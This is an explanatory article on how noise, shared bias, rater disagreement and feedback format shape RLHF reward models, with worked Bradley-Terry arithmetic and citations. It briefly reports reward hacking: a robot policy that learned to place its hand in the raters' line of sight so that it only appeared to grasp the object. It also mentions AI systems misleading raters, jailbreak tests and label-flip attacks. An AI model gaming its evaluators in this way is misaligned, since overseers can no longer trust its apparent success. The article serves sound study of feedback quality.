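# Which properties of human feedback matter most for the reward models learned from it

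## How a reward model learns from human judgments

A reward model is a program that learns from human judgments to score the outputs of an AI system. Developers use it in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method in which an AI system, called the policy, produces outputs, receives a score for each, and learns to produce more of the kind that scores well. In chess the rules supply the score, but no rule can score a condolence letter or an explanation of a tax form. Developers therefore pay people, called raters, to judge such outputs, and train the reward model to predict their judgments.

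*Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies et al., 2023) traces the popularity of the modern method to 2017 and divides it into three steps: raters judge outputs, developers fit a reward model to the judgments, and developers use the reward model's scores to train the policy. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng et al., 2023) points out that a reward model is practical because developers can build it with ordinary supervised learning, test it on its own, and use it to score behaviour that no rater has seen. The judgments are also fairly easy for people to make. *Lecture 8* of Lambert's course on RLHF notes that people can reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they could not write the better one.

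Human judgments are expensive. Lambert estimates that a typical contract for human data costs about $500,000 and that much of the first batches is thrown out. A developer who cannot fix every flaw in the judgments needs to know which flaws do the most harm, and that depends on how the judgments are used in training.

### One comparison, from rater to policy

Suppose someone asks a chatbot how long to boil an egg so that the yolk stays soft. The chatbot writes two answers. A recommends twelve minutes and B recommends six. A rater reads both and picks B, and the developers store the question, the winner and the loser. This judgment is a comparison. If the rater had scored B four out of five without seeing A, the judgment would have been a rating. Lambert reports that almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. Some interfaces let raters report how much better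 the winner is, on a five- or eight-point scale, but developers usually reduce this to a winner and a loser before training.

The reward model, usually a language model itself, reads the question with each answer and produces two numbers, r(A) and r(B). To turn these into a prediction about the rater, developers use a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a rater prefers B depends only on the gap between the two scores:

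P(B over A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(B) − r(A)

The formula gives 50% when there is no gap, 73% for a gap of 1.0, 88% for a gap of 2.0, and 95% for a gap of 3.0. Adding ten points to every score doesn't change these percentages because the gaps stay the same.

Training compares this prediction with the rater's actual choice using the cross-entropy loss, which for one comparison is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gave to that choice. If the gap is 1.0 in favour of B, the loss is 0.31 when the rater picks B and 1.31 when the rater picks A. The training procedure then adjusts the scores to reduce the loss. The size of the adjustment is proportional to the probability that the formula gave to the response the rater did not pick, which is 0.27 when the rater picks B and 0.73 when the rater picks A. If B is the better response, accidentally clicking A therefore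 moves the scores about 2.7 times as much as correctly choosing B, and in the wrong direction. Training still works because correct judgments normally outnumber such mistakes.

Over many judgments, the pulls balance at a gap that reflects how often raters choose B. If 100 raters judge the egg answers and 73 pick B, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.0. The comparisons don't directly record how much better the raters think B is. Casper and colleagues give an example of the problem this can cause. One kind of output is always worth 1 to the rater. Another is worth 10, but the rater sees its value in only 40% of cases and puts it at 0 in the rest. The second kind averages 4 in the rater's estimation, yet it loses 60% of the comparisons, and a reward model trained on them will score it lower.

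After that, the raters are no longer involved. The policy answers many new questions, the reward model scores the answers, and the training procedure makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Casper and colleagues note that without this penalty, language models often end up writing nonsense. If the reward model has learned an error from its raters, training rewards the policy for answers that fit that error.

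### Four properties of a judgment

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a 2026 survey written partly for statisticians, describes human feedback as noisy, subjective and heterogeneous. These adjectives conflate several things, and it helps to distinguish four properties.

Noise is error that varies at random from one judgment to the next. A bathroom scale that reads 70.2 kilos, then 69.7, then 70.4 is noisy, and the average of ten readings is usually closer to the true weight than a single reading. A tired rater who sometimes clicks the wrong button adds noise to comparisons. Researchers usually express error as a flip rate, the share of comparisons with the wrong recorded winner.

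Consistency is how closely judgments of the same item match. A teacher who gives an essay a B on Monday and a C on Friday has poor repeat consistency. Two teachers who give the same essay a B and a C have poor agreement. Noise lowers both, but other things can too. Researchers can observe inconsistency directly, but they have to infer how much of it comes from noise.

Expressiveness is how much of a rater's opinion the answer format lets them report. For example, a diner who loved the food but hated the service might leave three stars, and readers can't tell from the rating that the diner felt differently about the two.

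Calibration to the task is how well raters' knowledge, time and stated confidence match the difficulty of what they judge. If asked which of two Portuguese translations is better, a rater who knows no Portuguese will still answer, perhaps firmly, based on which looks longer or neater.

### Noise, bias and honest disagreement

Bias is an error in the same direction each time. A scale that always reads one kilo heavy may have no noise, but averaging a thousand readings will not correct it.

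Collecting more judgments of the same comparison reduces random errors but can reinforce errors that raters share. If each rater independently picks the wrong answer 20% of the time, the majority of five raters is wrong only about 6% of the time. But if a false answer sounds confident and each rater has an 80% chance of falling for it, the majority of five picks it 94% of the time, so the extra raters make the data worse.

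Casper and colleagues describe a case of this from robotics. Raters watched two-dimensional images of a robot hand that was supposed to grasp an object, and they could not tell whether the hand was at the object or only in front of it. The policy learned to move the hand into the raters' line of sight. Even careful raters could make this mistake, and they all made it because they shared the same poor view. Poor calibration to the task tends to turn into bias in this way.

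Raters can disagree because their tastes differ, which is neither noise nor bias. Lambert shows his students two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by different chatbots, and asks which is better. If 60% choose one and 40% the other, perhaps nobody has made an error. The Bradley-Terry model fits the same gap of about 0.4 between the poems' scores whether every rater wavers between them or two camps firmly prefer different ones. Casper and colleagues object that the usual techniques treat differences between raters as noise, so the majority's preferences win out over those of smaller groups. The agreement rates they collect, from 63% to 77% between raters or between raters and researchers, could reflect a good deal of noise or of real difference in taste.

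Asking the same raters again would help distinguish uncertainty from firm taste, since uncertain raters will sometimes change their answers and raters with firm tastes mostly will not. A factual mistake that a rater firmly believes would still look like a taste, though, unless someone can check the answer.

### Earlier ways of dividing the subject

*Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) surveys 141 papers and condenses their quality criteria into seven measures. In the table below, the first two measures concern the rater's experience, the next two the interface, and the last three the reward model.

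| Quality measure | Meaning | Matching property |
|---|---|---|
| Expressiveness | How well the feedback conveys what the rater intends | Expressiveness |
| Cognitive ease | How little effort and time the feedback takes, given the knowledge it demands | Calibration to the task |
| Definiteness | How well the system captures the rater's uncertainty and the uncertainty of the measurement | Calibration to the task, especially stated confidence |
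| Context independence | How little the feedback depends on the rater's circumstances and the setting | Consistency; bias where the setting always pushes one way |
| Precision | How little the feedback varies over repeated measurements | Noise and consistency |
| Unbiasedness | How free the feedback is of systematic error | Absence of bias, which good calibration to the task supports |
| Informativeness | How much the feedback adds to what the reward model already predicts | No single match; expressiveness contributes |

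Precision covers accuracy, repeatability, consistency and noise, so it does not separate careless raters from careful raters who disagree. Informativeness depends partly on which outputs the developers choose to show raters, since even a perfect judgment adds little if the reward model already predicts it with confidence.

Metz and colleagues also expect some of the measures to conflict. They argue that a choice between two options should be more repeatable than a score because the options are more distinct. Casper and colleagues similarly describe numerical ratings as more expressive than comparisons, but harder to give and more prone to inconsistency between raters. If that is right, a study that replaces comparisons with ratings changes both expressiveness and noise, so it cannot show which of them made the reward model better or worse.

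In 2023, Casper and colleagues divided the problems into tractable ones, which better methods could address within RLHF, and fundamental ones, which could be overcome only by a method that was no longer RLHF. They classed careless mistakes, unrepresentative raters, and restricted views like the one of the robot hand as tractable. The fundamental problems were tasks too hard for people to judge, raters whom an AI system can mislead, the trade-off between rich and cheap feedback, and the attempt to represent a diverse society with one reward function.

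Roughly, they considered noise fixable, and limited expressiveness, poor calibration on hard tasks and real disagreement not fully fixable, though they called the boundary soft. The distinction is also a limited guide to priorities, because a fixable flaw that nobody has fixed can do more harm than a permanent one that seldom arises.

### What studies measure

Studies of feedback quality report one or more of four outcomes:

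- Accuracy on held-out comparisons is the share of judgments, kept out of the training data, in which the reward model gives the higher score to the rater's choice.
- Correlation with a gold reward is how closely the learned scores follow a score that the experimenters treat as the truth.
- Quality of predicted probabilities is whether, for instance, raters pick the favoured answer in about 73% of the cases where the reward model predicts 73%.
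- Results of the trained policy are how good its outputs turn out to be after training on the reward model's scores.

Held-out accuracy is easy to compute, but errors in the raters' labels distort it. If the flip rate in the held-out set is 20%, a reward model that always ranks the two answers correctly gets an accuracy of 80%. Using a gold reward avoids this problem, but most tasks that need raters have no true score, so experimenters have to choose a substitute. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), for example, a single "gold-standard judge" stands in for human raters, supplying the training labels and also evaluating the policies. Policy results are the closest measure of what developers want, and higher reward-model accuracy can fail to improve them. Lambert calls this accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", and in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward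 Models* (2026) the most accurate judge did not always train the best policy.

### Where human judgments still train reward models

Much of current training needs no human rater, because a program can check a sum or run code against tests, and the result serves as the reward. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the technical report on the language model of that name, describes using automatic checkers and AI verifiers for logic, code and science. For tasks with no checkable answer, the developers train a reward model on pairwise preferences with a log-sigmoid loss, which is the same as the Bradley-Terry loss.

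Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) gives the fullest recent account of how human judgments fit into such a mixture. Microsoft trained its reward model only on human preference data, collected from raters at several vendors. Each training example shows several answers side by side, each with a score from 1 to 5, and the reward model learns to predict the scores as text. Its output is one of three signals. The second comes from AI judges, which are language models that grade answers against written criteria. They let the developers change the policy's behaviour quickly, without waiting for new human data. The third comes from automatic checks, which cover requests such as a word limit.

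Microsoft also used the signals to correct each other. The AI judges' criteria tended to make answers longer and more heavily formatted, so Microsoft used the reward model and the automatic checks to counter this. A safety judge can also overrule the reward model. This is useful because, in one audit, the reward model gave a score of 3 or more to 87.8% of the answers that broke Microsoft's safety policy.

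NVIDIA also uses human comparisons. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes a generative reward model, a language model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. It was trained on HelpSteer3, votes from the public comparison site Chatbot Arena, and synthetic safety data. HelpSteer3 holds 40,500 labelled preference examples with written human feedback, according to *RRC* (2026), a paper on turning generative reward models' verdicts into rewards. *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) adopted the same data mixture a few months later. *Nemotron 3 Nano* cites work in which generative reward models generalize better than traditional Bradley-Terry models, but *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still presents Bradley-Terry as the common model of preference data.

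The largest developers disclose less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* lists human-preference data among the material for the later stages of training, and Google (2026) repeats this in a summary of Gemini's training data. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) and SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* both mention "human and synthetic reward signals" in reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 mentions "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which would cover both human and AI judgments. For GPT-5.5, OpenAI refers to information from users, human trainers and researchers, a wider category than preferences. Human judgments probably still shape the leading models, but these statements do not show how much.

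Some researchers train reward models without any human-annotated data. The generative reward model in *ConsistRM* (2026), for example, trains itself, using the consistency of its own verdicts and critiques as the reward. It beat the alternatives in the paper's tests, including one that measured how well it predicted human votes from Chatbot Arena.

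## What theory predicts about random errors, biases and disagreement

To see what random slips do to a reward model, let p be the chance that a rater prefers B to A, and e the flip rate. The data then show a win for B in two cases. Either the rater prefers B and records it correctly, which has probability (1 − e)p, or she prefers A and a slip turns this into a vote for B, which has probability e(1 − p). Together:

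recorded p = e + (1 − 2e)p

*Provably Robust DPO* (Ray Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) starts from the same formula, which moves every probability towards 50% by multiplying its distance from 50% by 1 − 2e. If raters prefer B 90% of the time and a quarter of the records are wrong (e = 0.25), B wins 70% of the recorded comparisons. The Bradley-Terry gap is the log-odds of that share, ln(p / (1 − p)), so the reward model learns a gap of 0.85 instead of the 2.20 it would learn from clean data.

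B still comes out ahead, as it would at any flip rate below 50%. At 50% the records are random, and above 50% the reward model learns the reverse order.

Larger gaps shrink by a larger factor, though. At a flip rate of 25%, a 60% preference loses half its gap (0.41 becomes 0.20) and a 99% preference loses more than three quarters (4.60 becomes 1.07). No recorded probability can exceed 75%, so no pair can show a gap above 1.10. A developer could make up for even shrinking by weakening the penalty that keeps the policy near the original model, but uneven shrinking has no such simple remedy, because the scores understate large differences in quality more than small ones.

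Flips also produce data that no set of Bradley-Terry scores fits exactly. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the formula predicts that A beats C 99% of the time. Flipping 25% of the labels changes the three figures to 70%, 70% and 74%, but scores that fit the first two would predict 84% for the third. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026) prove in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* that training then produces the scores whose predictions are closest to the recorded probabilities, weighting each pair by how often raters compare it.

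A developer who knows the flip rate e can undo the shrinking. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues multiply the loss for the recorded choice by 1 − e, subtract e times the loss for the opposite choice, and divide the result by 1 − 2e. This corrected loss, averaged over the random flips, equals the loss on clean data. They derive it for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons without a separate reward model, and show that it also applies to reward models. In practice nobody knows e, so they tune it on validation data.

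### What random errors cost in labels

The corrected loss restores the gaps but doesn't recover the information lost to the flips. Flips at rate e multiply the signal by 1 − 2e, and the random error in an average of n judgments shrinks with the square root of n. Keeping the signal equally clear therefore takes about 1/(1 − 2e)² times as many judgments, which is 1.6 times as many at a flip rate of 10%, 4 times at 25%, 25 times at 40% and 100 times at 45%.

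If raters prefer B 55% of the time, it takes about 400 judgments with no labels randomly flipped to put the observed share two standard errors above 50%. It takes about 1,600 if 25% of labels are flipped, and about 10,000 if 40% are. The multiplier is larger for lopsided preferences (about 9 instead of 4 for a 90% preference at 25% flips), but those need only a handful of judgments when there are no flips. Reward models are trained on many similar comparisons rather than hundreds of judgments of one pair, and the same arithmetic applies to the pooled evidence.

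Two formal results support the formula. Ray Chowdhury and colleagues bound the error of their corrected method by a term proportional to 1/(1 − 2e) times √(d/n), where d is the number of parameters and n the number of comparisons. Solving for n gives the factor 1/(1 − 2e)². In *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study ordinary, uncorrected training over a limited number of steps. They assume that the model's internal representations of the examples form two clusters, one for each correct answer. If the clusters are tight and far apart, the model's error rate on new comparisons stays close to zero until the flip rate is near 50%, and with more data it stays low even closer to 50%. If the clusters are loose, the amount of data needed to withstand a given flip rate grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2e)².

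This result means that plain training tolerates a great deal of random error on questions with clear answers. But Im and Li measure only whether the model puts two outputs in the right order, so a model with badly shrunken gaps between outputs would still do well. The sharpest bounds of Ray Chowdhury and colleagues assume a policy built on fixed features, which a language model in training does not have. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion through a scaling law that keeps the same form with noisy labels but needs more comparisons before it applies.

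### What majority votes buy

Developers can also pay several raters to judge the same pair. If three raters each err independently 25% of the time, their majority is wrong about 16% of the time (all three err in 1.6% of cases and exactly two in 14.1%). With five raters, the majority is wrong about 10% of the time. The table applies the 1/(1 − 2e)² rule to these error rates.

| Raters per comparison | Error of the majority | Comparisons needed, relative to clean data | Judgments needed in total |
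|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 4.0 times | 4.0 times |
| 3 | 16% | 2.1 times | 6.3 times |
| 5 | 10% | 1.6 times | 8.0 times |

Having several raters vote on each comparison makes its label more accurate, but the reward model would learn more if the same raters judged new pairs instead. Voting can be the better choice if new prompts and outputs are expensive, or if the developers want to measure agreement. Very noisy raters have to be numerous for voting to work well. A bound in *Crowdsourced PAC Learning under Classification Noise* (2019) implies that the number of raters needed to reach a given error also grows with 1/(1 − 2e)².

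Taking the majority vote also discards how the raters split. If 73% of raters prefer B, the majority of five picks B 87% of the time, and a reward model trained on those majorities learns a reward gap of 1.9 instead of 1.0. Majority votes therefore make the model overconfident, whereas randomly flipped labels make it underconfident. *How many labelers do you have?* (2022) proves more generally that the probabilities of a model trained on majority votes get worse as raters are added, and that a model trained on the separate labels should do better. *The Majority Vote Paradigm Shift* (Purificato, Bucarelli and colleagues, 2025) works out when a simple majority is the best possible way to recover the true label, but that is a different goal from learning how strongly people prefer one response.

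### A bias that all raters share

All of this relies on errors that cancel. Now let every rater judge each output y by r(y) + b(y), where r is the reward that the developers want and b is a bonus for something irrelevant, such as length. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the log-odds that a rater picks A over B are

[r(A) + b(A)] − [r(B) + b(B)]

Training pushes the learned gap towards the log-odds in the data, so the reward model converges on r + b, which does not depend on the number of labels.

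Suppose the short answer B is better by 0.5, but raters give the long answer A a bonus of 1.0 for its length. They then pick A 62% of the time. Developers can estimate this share to within about 5 percentage points from 100 judgments and about half a point from 10,000, so collecting more judgments makes them very sure of a wrong ranking.

*Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences* (2026) models the average of M raters' labels as the true probability plus a systematic error and a random error of size at most 1/(2√M). Only the random error shrinks as M grows. If the systematic error is 3 percentage points, the random error can be larger until M reaches about 280. For a single pair, noise would therefore be the bigger concern at any realistic number of raters. But a preference for longer responses affects every comparison where the lengths differ, so the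 whole dataset provides evidence of it. With tens of thousands of comparisons, I would expect a shared bias like this to far outweigh the noise.

The labels cannot reveal such a bias either. Ferrara, Rumi and Bonchi (2026), in *BA-DPO*, model each rater as having a personal bias towards a chosen attribute, such as length. The votes can be used to estimate how raters' biases differ, but not their average bias, because raising every rater's bias by the same amount and lowering the attribute's true reward to match leaves the probability of every vote unchanged. The data therefore look the same whether long answers are really better or everyone overrates them. Settling the matter requires something beyond the votes, such as checked answers or a decision about how often the attribute should appear. Ferrara and colleagues call this a normative choice.

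Even a small bias in the feedback can grow in the trained policy. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) gives the example of a shift from 50% to 53% in raters' choices, which corresponds to a reward gap of 0.12. By the formula of Ferrara and colleagues, a bias that adds c to the reward for an attribute multiplies the policy's odds of producing that attribute by e^(c/β), where e is now the base of the natural logarithm and β is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the original model. With β at 0.1, a gap of 0.12 more than triples the odds.

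### Raters who want different things

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove in *Distributional Preference Learning* that when raters' tastes differ, a reward model trained on their pooled comparisons ranks outputs by Borda count, a score from a voting rule. An output's Borda count is the average probability that a rater prefers it to another output.

*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains why the reward model gives a higher score to an output that wins more often. Training converges when each output's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, equals its recorded win rate, and the predicted rate rises with the output's score.

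In a hypothetical example where raters make no mistakes, 60% of them rank three answers A, B, C, and the other 40% rank them B, C, A.

| Answer | Share who prefer it to A | Share who prefer it to B | Share who prefer it to C | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

The pooled model ranks B first, although 60% of raters prefer A to B. When fitted to these figures, the Bradley-Terry score for B is about 0.3 higher than the score for A, so the model predicts that 58% of raters will choose B over A when only 40% do. Collecting more labels would make this prediction vary less from sample to sample but would not make it more accurate.

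Whether B is the wrong answer depends on the standard. A beats every other option in a head-to-head vote, which makes it what voting theorists call a Condorcet winner, and by that standard B is wrong. But the smaller camp ranks A last, while nobody ranks B below second, so B is the better choice if the larger camp barely cares and the smaller camp cares a lot. Comparisons don't record how strongly raters care, and Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit to raters from comparisons alone. In their example, a chatbot for college applicants learns to leave out a grant for low-income students because most users are better off and slightly prefer other content, even though the few who need the grant lose a great deal.

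The ranking also depends on which answers the developers choose to show. Without C, A beats B by 60% to 40%. If the developers draw the answers for each comparison at random, B leads only when C makes up more than a fifth of the draws. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this sensitivity among the known faults of Borda-like rules, where adding near-copies of one option can change the winner. Raters can also exploit the rule. If the larger camp falsely reported preferring C to B, A would come first.

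Siththaranjan and colleagues show that some disagreement is harmless. If personal tastes add independent random amounts to each output's value, drawn from the same distribution for every output, the pooled order matches the order of average value. The two orders can differ when tastes are tied to particular outputs, as in the two camps.

The theorem assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give each output any score. Real reward models must share parameters across outputs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a proof by Ge and colleagues that, with this constraint, a linear reward model can misrank even a pair on which all raters agree. By contrast, *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a result of Xiao and colleagues in which RLHF respects majorities if only one rater labels each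 comparison. Many developers collect data this way, but a model that generalizes across similar outputs probably still combines the judgments of the different raters who labeled them.

Siththaranjan and colleagues found a practical case in Anthropic's HH-RLHF data, where raters judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The pooled data did not indicate which standard a rater had used. They tested reward models on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. A model trained on the helpfulness data scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 52% of cases, compared with 4% for a model trained on the harmlessness data and 25% for a model trained on both.

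### Errors that depend on the item

So far we have assumed that the flip rate is the same for every comparison. Real raters err more on some comparisons than others, and how much this matters depends on which ones.

Labeling errors do little harm when they occur mostly between outputs with similar rewards. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) simulates labels that are more likely to be correct the more the two outputs' gold rewards differ. Errors of this kind shrink every reward gap by the same factor, which is equivalent to lowering the rationality coefficient. The ranking of outputs stays the same, and the labels still follow a Bradley-Terry model.

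Errors that depend on the content are worse than errors spread evenly across items. If raters err 10% of the time on four fifths of the items and 60% of the time on the rest, perhaps because those contain a persuasive mistake, the average error rate is 20%. Taking the majority of five raters cuts it only to 14%, compared with 6% if the errors were uniform. Adding more raters pushes it back up towards 20%, because the errors on the hard fifth act like a shared bias and the majority becomes increasingly certain to be wrong there.

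The ranking can go wrong even when every flip rate is below 50%. Suppose raters prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 90% and B to C 88%. If 40% of the judgments of A against C are flipped and no others are, A's recorded wins over C drop to 58%. A still wins most comparisons with both B and C, but its Borda count falls from 73% to 57%, below B's 67%, and the reward model ranks B first. Uniform flips could not cause this, because they pull all Borda counts towards 50% in the same proportion.

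Inferences from strong preferences are especially sensitive to errors. If A and B each beat C 99% of the time and no rater compares A with B, the Bradley-Terry model implies that A and B are equally good. Flipping 1% of the judgments of A against C lowers the predicted chance that A beats B from 50% to 33%. *Strong Preferences Affect the Robustness of Preference Models and Value Alignment* (2024) derives the formula for this sensitivity.

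Some guarantees still hold when errors depend on the item. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (2016) proves that, for a broad class of such errors, the noisy probabilities keep the order of the clean ones. Im and Li expect their theorem to hold with the average flip rate in place of a constant one. But their argument limits how many labels are wrong and barely addresses which items are mislabeled, the source of the damage in the examples above.

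Correction also gets harder, because a recorded share of 58% could come from a true preference of 90% with 40% flips or from a true preference of 58% with none, and the votes alone don't show which. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) proposes a loss that ignores a comparison when its estimated flip rate is 50% and can reverse it above that, so the correction depends on an accurate estimate. In simulations in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026), weighting comparisons by their apparent reliability lowered the relative error of the learned parameters by 0.25 compared with ordinary DPO under random flips, but by only 0.14 when the flips depended on the outputs' features. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026) proves bounds for the worst case, in which an attacker chooses up to a fixed number of labels to flip, but only for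 log-linear policies.

### What an experimenter would see as labels are added

If labels are flipped at random, the reward model's agreement with a gold reward should keep rising with more data towards the level reached with clean labels. At a flip rate of 25%, it should take four times as many labels to reach the same agreement. Extra raters per comparison should help, and a few thousand carefully checked labels should be as useful as many more ordinary ones.

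If raters share a bias, the reward model's agreement with the gold reward should rise at first and then stall. Accuracy on held-out judgments from the same raters would not reveal this, because those judgments contain the same bias. Taking majority votes should either lower the level at which agreement stalls or leave it unchanged. Using better-informed raters, or comparing outputs that match on the biased attribute, should raise it.

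When raters really disagree, held-out accuracy should stall even though each rater is perfectly consistent. In the example of the two camps, it would stop at 67%, while following the majority on each pair would reach 73%. Training a separate reward model for each camp would raise accuracy to 100%. Separate models would not bring this improvement if the errors were random flips or a bias that all raters shared.

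A curve that looks flat is weak evidence for any of these. At a flip rate of 40%, going from 10,000 to 20,000 labels helps about as much as going from 400 to 800 clean ones, so an experimenter who stopped at 20,000 could easily mistake slow progress for a ceiling.

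## What theory predicts about richer answers and wrong models of the rater

Developers who find that comparisons give too little information can ask raters for more, such as a grade, a corrected answer or an answer written from scratch. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, treat each of these kinds of feedback as a choice from a set of options and map each option to a behaviour of the AI system. The option a rater picks is evidence that the matching behaviour has a high reward.

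### Four formats as choices

The table applies this idea to the question about boiling an egg, where answer A recommended twelve minutes and B six.

| Format | Options the rater chooses from | Behaviour each option stands for |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison | {A, B} | The chosen answer |
| Rating of B | {(B, 1), (B, 2), (B, 3), (B, 4), (B, 5)} | B, whatever the grade |
| Demonstration | Every answer the rater could have written | The answer the rater writes |
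| Correction of B | Every edit the rater could have made to B | B with that edit |

The row for ratings follows *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025), which represents a rating as a behaviour paired with a number between two limits. Jeon and colleagues developed their scheme for robots. A person corrects the robot by pushing its arm, and the scheme represents this correction as the arm's original path, bent smoothly to include the push.

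They then assume that better options are more likely to be chosen:

P(c) = exp(k × r(c)) / (the sum of exp(k × r(c′)) over every option c′)

Here r(c) is the reward of the behaviour that option c stands for, and k is the rationality coefficient. At k = 0 the rater picks at random, and as k grows she picks the best option more reliably. With two options and k = 1, this is the Bradley-Terry model. Jeon and colleagues justify the formula as the one that requires the fewest assumptions about a rater whose choices fall short of the best option by a given amount on average.

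Ratings don't fit the formula well, because all five grades stand for the same behaviour and the formula gives each a 20% chance however good B is. The developer has to add a rule matching grades to rewards, and raters may not all follow the same rule. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons have a similar problem. Jeon and colleagues cite experiments in which people praised or punished a system relative to what they expected of it. The paper therefore interprets a thumbs-down as a preference for the expected behaviour over the actual one, but the developer usually doesn't know what the rater expected.

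### Measuring expressiveness in bits

One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely beforehand. A comparison therefore carries at most 1 bit. If the recorded winner is wrong with probability e, it carries

1 + e × log₂(e) + (1 − e) × log₂(1 − e)

bits, which is 0.53 at a flip rate of 10%, 0.19 at 25% and 0.03 at 40%. As e approaches 50%, the figure shrinks in proportion to (1 − 2e)², which matches the earlier result for how many extra labels random flips cost.

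A five-point rating can carry up to 2.32 bits, and a demonstration chosen from 1,000 possible answers almost 10. Errors reduce these figures too. Suppose all five grades are equally common and a rater who errs is equally likely to give any of the four wrong grades:

| Share of wrong grades | Bits per rating |
|---|---|
| 0% | 2.32 |
| 25% | 1.01 |
| 50% | 0.32 |
| 60% | 0.15 |

By this count, a rating carries more information than a comparison that is flipped 25% of the time, as long as fewer than about 57% of the grades are wrong. Real raters would more often err by choosing a neighbouring grade, which does less harm. But the developer can't tell from a grade for B whether B beats A until someone has graded A on the same scale.

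Finer formats can also make the basic judgment worse. Suppose raters also report whether the winner is slightly or much better, which raises the ceiling to 2 bits, but the extra question distracts them and the flip rate rises from 25% to 30%. The choice of winner then carries 0.12 bits instead of 0.19. If the two kinds of error are independent, the finer format loses information overall unless raters get the strength right at least about 65% of the time. Only experiments with people can show how fast errors grow as the format gets finer.

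The number of bits in a rater's feedback doesn't show whether the information is about the right thing. For example, a rater who always picks the longer answer can supply a full bit per comparison, all of it about length.

### What unlimited data can settle

Some questions about the reward can't be settled no matter how many judgments the developer collects. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which rewards would fit an unlimited supply of each kind of feedback. The table gives its main results for the total reward of a behaviour.

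| Feedback | What unlimited data reveal |
|---|---|
| Comparisons with errors that follow the formula, k known | The gap between any two behaviours, so only a constant added to every reward stays open |
| Comparisons without errors | The order of the behaviours, but not in general the size of the gaps |
| Exact numerical scores | The rewards themselves |
| Error-free choices between gambles on behaviours | The size of each gap relative to the others, but not the overall scale |
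| Demonstrations by someone who always acts optimally | Which actions are best in the situations the person meets |

The scores in the third row are idealized ratings, with no errors and a scale that every rater uses the same way. This catalogue doesn't include corrections. An error-free correction shows that the edited answer is at least as good as any other edit the rater could have made, so it too would reveal only how answers rank.

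Uncertainty about the reward is harmless if every reward that fits the data leads to the same policy. Skalse and colleagues conclude that most feedback formats are good enough for finding the best policy in the environment where the data came from. Error-free comparisons are an exception when outcomes depend on chance. Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C, and the developer has to choose between a policy that always gives B and one that gives A or C with equal probability. If the rewards for A, B and C are 10, 1 and 0, the mixed policy is better because it averages 5 instead of 1. If they are 10, 9 and 0, always giving B is better. Both sets of rewards fit the raters' comparisons, so the comparisons can't determine which policy is better.

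Training a chatbot involves trade-offs, because a change that improves its answers to some questions often makes others worse. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) proves that no algorithm that learns only from which answer is better can always select the model people would most prefer. Ranking the answers to each question doesn't show how much an improvement on one question is worth compared with a loss on another.

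### Why some errors are informative

Comparisons with errors reveal more than comparisons without them. Suppose B is better than A by 1.0, and D is better than C by 3.0. A rater who never errs picks B and D every time, so her choices don't show which gap is larger. With k = 1, a rater who follows the formula picks B 73% of the time and D 95% of the time, and the developer can calculate both gaps from these percentages.

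Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, prove an extreme version of this. They construct decisions between two options in which an error-prone person's choice frequencies identify the reward exactly from any number of candidates, while a perfectly rational person's choices give no information about it.

The developer needs many judgments to measure these frequencies, though. The formula implies the following numbers for estimating one gap with a standard error of 10%, if the developer knows k:

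| Share of comparisons the rater gets wrong | Judgments needed |
|---|---|
| 40% | about 2,500 |
| 25% | about 440 |
| 8% | about 230 |
| 1% | about 480 |
| 0.1% | about 2,100 |

An error rate of about 8% is therefore close to ideal for measuring how much better one answer is than another, but fewer errors are always preferable for finding out which answer is better.

This benefit requires errors to become rarer as the gap grows, exactly as in the formula. If the errors are misclicks at a constant rate, the size of the gaps can't be inferred from the answers. Skalse and colleagues warn that their result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors.

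Even errors of the right form may be a poor measure of how much a difference matters, because they depend on how easily raters notice it. If 95% of raters prefer the text without a spelling mistake, but only 60% prefer the text with the correct drug dose because the others don't notice the wrong one, the learned reward gap for the spelling mistake is about seven times the gap for the dose.

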